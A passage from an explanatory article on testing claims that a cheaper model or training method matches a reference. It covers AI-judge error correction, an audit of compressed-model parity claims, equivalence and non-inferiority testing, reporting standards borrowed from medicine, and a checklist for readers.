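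Calderon also co-developed *AltRA-Test*, which does not require the same people to judge every item. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human verdicts for each, replaces one with the AI's verdict and compares alpha before and after. The AI passes if it is unlikely to have increased disagreement by more than 10%. Of 201 combinations of AI judge and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt that asked the AI to reason first, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each combination.

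One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations, however, an AI that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which rules out many preference datasets.

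Passing such a test shows that the AI is about as good as one typical annotator. If a typical annotator is right only 65% of the time, the AI judge may be just as likely to miss a loss in quality. The test also does not check whether the AI favours one of the two training methods, so the laboratory should include answers from both and compare the AI's errors in each direction. An AI that makes verdicts more uniform is also a poor substitute for human annotators when differences in taste matter, and Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of their test for that case.

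### Correcting an AI judge with human verdicts

A laboratory can also keep an imperfect AI judge and correct its results. People judge a sample of the pairs, and the laboratory uses their verdicts to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$. Solving the earlier equation for the true win rate gives

$$\hat{w} = \frac{w_{\text{observed}} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen introduced this formula in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both samples. In the invented case, with $q_1 = q_0 = 0.65$, the formula converts the observed 47% back to 40%.

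Correcting for the judge's errors makes the interval much wider. Even if the laboratory knew the judge's accuracy exactly, the 95% interval from 3,000 comparisons would run from 34% to 46%. If it estimated the accuracy from 200 human verdicts, split evenly between pairs won by each method, the interval would run from about 17% to 63%. Using 200 human verdicts on randomly chosen pairs, with no AI judge, would give 33% to 47%.

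The correction is worthwhile if the AI judge is accurate enough. If AI verdicts are practically free and the judge is equally accurate in both directions, the result of Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that the judge must match the human verdict at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat using human judges alone. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. The correction reduced bias for all six chatbots in the Arena test, but the average 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide for a 5-point margin.

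Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the AI judge's average over all pairs and adds the average difference between human and AI verdicts on the sample that people judged. It can be more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula, but it may be biased if the cheaper method wins more often in that sample than in the full test. Drawing the sample at random from the test prompts avoids this bias. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the win rates differ, provided the judge's error rates are the same in the sample and the full test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and allows them to vary between types of answer.

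Error rates can also differ between models. Suppose an AI judge marks each model's answers as right or wrong, and both models actually answer 60% of the questions correctly. If the judge is 65% accurate on one model's answers and 75% accurate on the other's, the models will score 53% and 55%. Correcting both scores with the error rates from the first model increases this false difference from 2 points to 6.7.

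*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge's quality depended on which model's answers it was marking. The paper measures quality as $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the proportions of correct and incorrect answers that the judge marks correctly. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, $J$ was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates could reverse the comparison and give a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

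Two training methods can produce answers that differ in style or length, so a judge's error rates may differ between them. The laboratory should collect human verdicts on both methods' answers and report $J$ for each. If the two values clearly differ, it has to correct the estimate for each method separately. If either value is close to zero, dividing by it makes the estimate so unstable that the human verdicts alone are more informative.

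## How parity claims are misreported and how to check one

Most published claims of parity leave out information a reader needs to test them. Singh audited 17 claims that a compressed language model does as well as the original. Seven came from research papers, seven from official model cards and company blogs, and three from vendors' documentation. Singh fixed the selection rules and the list of claims before judging any of them.

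One claim did not qualify because it appeared only as a number in a table, and the rules required a sentence or a caption. None of the other 16 claims had a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that was a measured result. Singh searched the full text of every source and found the word "margin" only in page formatting and in claims of winning by a large margin. No source released item-level results for the tasks in its claim, although three model cards released them for other tasks.

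Singh could not assess five of the claims. Two relied on a chart, with no sample size or baseline score. Two others gave no baseline result. The fifth was about image captions scored on a graded scale, which Singh could not assess because the method handles only answers marked right or wrong.

Ten of the other 11 evaluations had enough questions for an equivalence test, according to Singh's formula with a 2-point margin and the discordance rate typical of similar compressed models. Singh did not call any of the claims false and thought several were very probably correct.

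That formula underestimates the number of questions needed to show equivalence, but correcting it leaves the count at ten. The exception is the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, whose test had 1,838 questions. By Singh's formula, it needed 2,010 at the typical discordance rate for comparable models, or 1,364 at the lower-quartile rate. The corrected figures are about 2,780 and 1,890, so the test was too small at either rate. The shortfall is modest, since at the typical rate an equally good model would still have had a 54% chance of passing an equivalence test and a 77% chance of passing a non-inferiority test.

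The counts pool all the benchmarks behind each claim, so an evaluation that is large enough overall can still be too small to rule out a 2-point loss on any single benchmark. A 2-point margin is also large for a loss described as negligible. With a 1-point margin and the corrected formula, ten evaluations are still large enough at the typical discordance rate, but only seven are at the upper-quartile rate.

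So most of the people who made these claims had already collected enough data to test them. They only needed to state a margin, run the test and publish the individual results in a file of a few megabytes.

Singh does not present the 16 sources as a sample of the whole field, and the selection rules probably missed the least explicit claims. Six of the model cards came from one publisher and had the same kind of results table. Three stated a recovery percentage in a sentence, two put the scores side by side without comment, and one gave the figure only in the table, so it was excluded. A reader would probably take all six as claims of parity.

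The audit itself also contained a mistake. For ten days, its published count of undersized evaluations was four, because Singh had treated each source's largest reported difference as its margin. Singh withdrew that count, explaining that a margin is a tolerance chosen beforehand, not a measured result.

### How a recovery percentage flatters

A recovery percentage is the new model's score divided by the reference's. In the invented example, it is 73.0/74.0 = 98.6%, which makes the loss look negligible because it includes the 64.0 points that the untreated baseline already scored. The cheaper method kept 9 of the 10 points that the reference gained over that baseline, or 90%. The table adds the results for the mostly easy questions from the third section.

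| Questions | Model | Score | Recovery | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Untreated baseline | 64.0 | 86.5% | 0% |
| Original | Cheaper method | 73.0 | 98.6% | 90% |
| Mostly easy | Untreated baseline | 92.8 | 97.9% | 0% |
| Mostly easy | Cheaper method | 94.6 | 99.8% | 90% |

On the easy questions, a model with no alignment training has a recovery of 97.9%. The share of the reference's gain is more informative but much less certain. Even if that gain were exactly 10 points, the 95% interval for the difference (-3.55 to +1.55) would put the share anywhere from about 65% to 115%.

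A compressed model has no untreated baseline, so the natural floor is the score from guessing. Recovery calculated from an average can still be very misleading. The pruned Llama model in the sixth section averaged 29.50 over six benchmarks, against 29.07 for the original, a recovery of 101.5%, but its recovery on hard mathematics was 67%.

When the reference score is near the top of the scale, a high recovery percentage hides a large relative increase in the error rate. If the reference scores 95%, a method with 99% recovery scores 94.05%, so its error rate is 5.95% instead of 5%, about a fifth higher.

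### Warning signs in a paper

Five patterns account for many weak claims of parity, and a reader can usually spot them without the data.

| Pattern | How it appears | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A non-significant difference read as equality | "p > 0.05", followed by "comparable" or "on par" | A margin, and an interval that stays within it |
| No interval | Two scores in a table, described as "within half a point" | The number of questions and the discordance rate |
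| One run per method | A single score, or a "±" that reflects only the choice of questions | The number of separate training runs |
| A changed objective | An introduction that promises an improvement and results that are "competitive" | A dated plan, or an earlier version of the paper |
| Selective benchmarks | "Comparable on most tasks", or different benchmarks in different tables | The full list of tests, including those in the reference method's own paper |

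When a paper gives no interval, a reader can estimate one. For two models tested on the same $n$ questions, the 90% interval extends about $1.645\sqrt{p_d/n}$ either side of the difference, where $p_d$ is the discordance rate. On the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, with a discordance rate of 17%, the interval extends 1.9 points either side. With a 2-point margin, the two models would count as equivalent only if their scores were within about 0.1 point of each other, and the conclusion would apply only to those two models.

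Selecting which benchmarks to report can hide a substantial loss even when every reported figure is accurate. Suppose a cheaper method is truly 2 points worse on each of 12 benchmarks, and each measured difference has an independent standard error of 1.3 points. If the researchers report only the five most favourable results, the average reported loss will be about 0.9 points. A reader can suspect selection when a paper leaves out a standard benchmark without explanation, but only a list of benchmarks fixed in advance can rule it out.

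### AI feedback against human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) show the first pattern in *RLAIF*, the first version of their comparison. They collected 1,200 ratings of summaries of Reddit posts. Each rater saw one post with four summaries and ranked them without ties. The summaries came from the model trained with AI feedback, the model trained with human feedback, the untreated baseline and a person.

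The models' win rates against the baseline were 71% and 73%. A two-sample t-test on these rates gave p = 0.25, and the researchers concluded that the methods were comparable. Readers can calculate confidence intervals from the win rates and the sample size.

| Comparison | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI-feedback model's win rate against the human-feedback model | 50% | 47.2% to 52.8% |
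| Difference between their win rates against the baseline | -2 points | -5.6 to +1.6 points |

The direct comparison therefore excludes a win rate below about 47%. The AI-feedback model would have passed a preset threshold of 45% but not 48%. The t-test was a poor basis for the claim, but the data support parity between these two models reasonably well.

These intervals treat the 1,200 ratings as independent. According to a later version of the paper, three people rated each item. If the 1,200 ratings covered only 400 posts and the three raters always agreed, the lower limit for the direct comparison would fall to 45.1%. Raters sometimes disagree, so the correct limit would be between 45.1% and 47.2%.

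Length is a bigger concern. A statistical adjustment for summary length lowered the AI-feedback model's win rate against the human-feedback model from 50% to 47%. If the standard error stayed about the same, the 95% interval would run from roughly 44% to 50%, and the model would no longer pass a 45% threshold. But the adjustment may not be reliable. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect, and a 3-point correction is surprisingly large when the two models' summaries averaged almost the same length, 164 and 161 characters.

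Raters can also prefer two models equally often when the models differ in ways that matter to some users. When the researchers read the summaries, they found that the AI-feedback model seemed less likely to invent facts but sometimes wrote less coherently. A service that needs accurate summaries might prefer that model, even though raters liked the two equally.

The evidence about the methods in general is weaker, because the raters judged only one finished model from each. For each method, the researchers chose the final checkpoint from four candidates, using another language model's verdicts and their own reading of a dozen examples. Applying the same rule to both was fair in principle, but an AI judge may be better at finding a good checkpoint for a model trained on AI preferences.

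### What later papers made of the claim

The first version of the paper covered only summarization and left other tasks to future work. Later descriptions are broader. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI feedback as "comparable to or even superior to" human feedback, as judged by human raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* claims only a match, but its summary of the result gives no margin or interval either. The later test of harmless dialogue gives some support for "superior", since the AI-feedback model gave more harmless answers, but the word does not describe the summarization result.

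*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) is a reason to be cautious about extending the claim. Many AI-feedback projects first train a model on answers written by a weaker "teacher" such as GPT-3.5, then on the judgements of a stronger "critic" such as GPT-4. The study attributes virtually all the gain from the second stage to the critic being stronger than the teacher. Training only on answers written by GPT-4 worked better than existing two-stage methods. The gain from the second stage also varied considerably with the base model, the critic and the evaluation method.

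The study tests whether the reinforcement learning stage is worthwhile, not whether AI labels can replace human ones, so its result does not refute the earlier comparison. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used an AI labeller no larger than the model being trained, and raters still preferred the result to the baseline 68% of the time. So a stronger labeller was not the only source of the gain in their setting. But if the gain from AI feedback depends on the base model and the critic, parity with human feedback may depend on them too, and a laboratory using different models would need to test for parity again.

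### Direct preference optimization and PPO

A second parity claim compares two training algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for the last stage of human-feedback training. It trains the model to give answers that a reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If DPO performed as well as PPO, a laboratory could use a simpler procedure.

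*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a small example in which the two methods behave very differently. For one pair, with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose there are three possible answers. The starting model never gives the third, and the data show only that people prefer the first to the second.

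| Model | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one possible result | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The loss depends only on the first two answers, and it approaches its minimum as the probability of the second approaches zero. DPO can therefore move most of the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged. PPO cannot, because its penalty rules out any answer the starting model never gives.

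In this example, both models would rank the two answers correctly every time, so a ranking test would make the methods appear equal. But when answering freely, the DPO model would give the unjudged answer nine times out of ten. The example proves that this failure is possible but not that it is common, so it cannot settle whether DPO matches PPO in practice. A claim that it does should be based on freely written answers, including answers to prompts unlike those in the preference data.

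### Two gaps of the same size

Singh's 2026 comparison of GPTQ and AWQ, described in the fourth section, shows why a small gap in scores is not enough to judge parity. For Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ scored about 0.6 points higher than AWQ on both benchmarks, which many researchers would call parity. The paper reports no equivalence result for the mathematics comparison, but it publishes the differences for all five calibration samples, which are enough for a t-test.

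| Benchmark | GPTQ minus AWQ, by sample (points) | Average | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | +0.7, +0.9, +0.2, +0.1, +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 to +1.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | +2.2, +1.6, -2.3, +0.2, +1.2 | +0.6 | -1.1 to +2.3 |

Singh had registered a margin of 2 points. With that margin, the methods are equivalent on the MMLU questions, although GPTQ is probably slightly better, since the 95% interval just excludes zero. The mathematics results don't establish equivalence. On those problems, GPTQ counts as non-inferior to AWQ, because the interval excludes a loss of 2 points, but AWQ has not been shown to be non-inferior to GPTQ. Someone using AWQ could switch to GPTQ on this evidence, but someone using GPTQ would need more evidence to switch to AWQ.

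These verdicts apply to one model and to the questions in the two tests. With only five samples, they also depend on the differences being roughly normally distributed.

### Testing non-inferiority and then superiority

A laboratory can use one experiment to test whether its cheaper method is nearly as good as the reference and whether it is better, provided it plans both tests in advance. It first checks whether the whole 95% interval lies above the negative margin. If it doesn't, the laboratory stops. If it does, the laboratory checks whether the same interval also lies above zero.

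Testing for non-inferiority first and then for superiority needs no correction for multiple tests when there is a single outcome. If the cheaper method is truly worse by at least the margin, a false claim is possible only if the method passes the non-inferiority test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If the method is worse by less than the margin, or exactly equal, the non-inferiority claim is true and only the superiority claim can be false. The superiority test also produces a false claim at most 2.5% of the time.

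Testing additional outcomes can raise the risk of a false claim. Suppose a laboratory shows that a method is non-inferior in accuracy, then tests in parallel whether it is superior in accuracy and non-inferior in safety. If it is neither, the risk of at least one false claim can reach about 5%. The laboratory can avoid this by running all the tests in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure, or by dividing the error rate between the last two tests. The European Medicines Agency therefore expects researchers to specify all objectives beforehand and include them in a multiple-testing plan, even when several tests use the same interval.

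Under the agency's draft guideline, a trial designed to show superiority can rarely become a non-inferiority trial once it has started. The change is often an attempt to rescue a failed trial, and nobody has set a margin without knowing the data. The comparison drug may also be unsuitable, and lapses in the conduct of the trial that would only have made superiority harder to show can make the new drug falsely appear as good as the comparison drug.

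All of these problems apply to machine learning. Researchers who expect to beat a reference method have little reason to tune it well, to include a degraded arm or to check that their benchmark can detect a small loss.

The result is still worth reporting. The researchers can say that they looked for an improvement and did not find one, and give the interval so that readers can compare it with their own margins. If the result looks promising, a new experiment with a margin set beforehand can test it properly.

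### What medical journals require

Medical journals try to prevent such problems with a reporting checklist called CONSORT. The current version, CONSORT (2025), requires authors to state whether a trial was exploratory or was designed to show superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. They must also explain important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned analyses, and say where readers can find the data and statistical code.

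A separate extension covers non-inferiority and equivalence trials. The EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) announced its latest revision, and ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* still lists the extension for use with the new checklist. According to *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review from 2010, the extension requires authors to report:

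- the margin and how they chose it;
- how they calculated the sample size;
- whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided;
- how closely the patients, treatments and outcomes match those in the trials that first showed the reference drug to work.

In AI, the last requirement means that a laboratory relying on an earlier paper for the reference method's gain should report any differences from that paper in the base model, prompts, scoring rules and training settings.

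Reviews of medical trials have found that authors nearly always report the margin but often do not explain it. A 2010 review of 232 drug trials found that 97.8% gave a margin, but only 45.7% described how the researchers chose it. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials*, a 2017 review, found no explanation for 158 of 273 margins. Articles in high-impact journals were more likely to explain the margin. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a 2024 review, found a margin in nearly all trials and a justification in about half, compared with 30% to 45% in earlier reviews. It also cites an earlier finding that margins often exceed the benefits seen in superiority trials of heart treatments.

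Reports can also omit basic details. *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* (Schiller, Burchardi and colleagues, 2012) assessed 209 reports and found that half did not describe how the researchers randomly assigned patients to treatments.

Medical reporting is therefore far from perfect, but it is much better than the reporting in the claims Singh audited, none of which had a margin. These reviews can't show how much of the difference is due to CONSORT, because regulators also require a margin. They do suggest that a checklist for AI papers should ask for both the margin and the reason for choosing it, since authors readily give a margin without a reason.

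### A five-line standard for AI papers

Singh proposes that anyone who claims a compressed model is equivalent to the original should:

1. state a margin;
2. run the paired equivalence test at that margin;
3. report the discordance rate next to the difference in accuracy;
4. compare the number of questions used with the number required;
5. release the results for individual questions.

The fifth line is the most useful, because it lets readers run the other checks themselves. They can apply a stricter margin, look for losses on particular subjects and correct mistakes in the analysis. If the questions must stay secret, the laboratory can still release an identifier for each question and show whether each model answered it correctly.

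Singh suggests using the standard for any two similar models, including different versions of a model and models made by different methods. It works well for two finished models with right-or-wrong scores. For a claim about training methods, it leaves out several things that can change the conclusion, most importantly repeated training. A laboratory could follow all five lines of the standard with one model from each method and learn nothing about the variation between runs. Singh's experiment with calibration samples shows this risk.

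The standard also does not require an untreated baseline, so a laboratory could meet it with a benchmark on which the reference method makes no difference. It does not require a reason for the margin, equal tuning of the two methods or a count of failed runs. The question counts in Singh's tables are probably too low for separately trained models, for the reasons given in the fifth section.

Singh's tables do not cover ratings by AI judges or other graded scores. For a win rate, the laboratory should report the counts of wins, losses and ties instead of the discordance rate, along with how often the judges agreed.

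### A checklist for readers

These questions will catch most unsupported claims of parity. A reader can start with the first two, since many papers answer neither.

1. What margin did the researchers set, when, and why is a smaller loss unimportant?
2. Does the correct confidence interval lie within that margin?
3. Is the claim about two finished models or about two training methods? If it is about methods, how many complete runs did each one have?
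4. Did the reference method clearly beat the untreated baseline on the same test, by about its usual amount?
5. Did both methods get the same tuning and the same rule for choosing checkpoints, and what happened to failed runs?
6. Do the tests measure what the claim is about, and did the researchers choose them in advance?
7. Are the results for individual questions or judgements available?

The wording of a claim should match the verdict. The sentences below use the invented results from the first section, all with a 2-point margin set in advance.

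| Verdict | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Superior | "The cheaper model scored 1.5 points higher than the reference (95% interval 0.4 to 2.6 points higher)." |
| Non-inferior | "The cheaper model is non-inferior to the reference: the 95% interval runs from 1.0 point lower to 2.2 points higher, which excludes a loss of 2 points." |
| Equivalent | "The two models are equivalent within 2 points: the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 1.0 point higher." |
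| Inconclusive | "The cheaper model scored 1.0 point lower, but the 95% interval runs from 3.6 points lower to 1.6 points higher, so we cannot say whether its loss is smaller than 2 points." |
| Inferior | "The cheaper model is worse than the reference by more than our margin: it scored 3.5 points lower (95% interval 2.3 to 4.7 points lower)." |
| Detectably worse, yet non-inferior | "The cheaper model is slightly worse than the reference, by 0.3 to 1.7 points (95% interval), which is within our margin of 2 points." |

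Each sentence refers to models, and an author can write "method" instead only if the interval comes from repeated training runs. In an abstract, the author can shorten the inconclusive result to "our experiment was too small to show whether the cheaper model is as good". This is less attractive than "comparable performance", but it shows other laboratories that the question is still open and that a larger experiment would be worth running.
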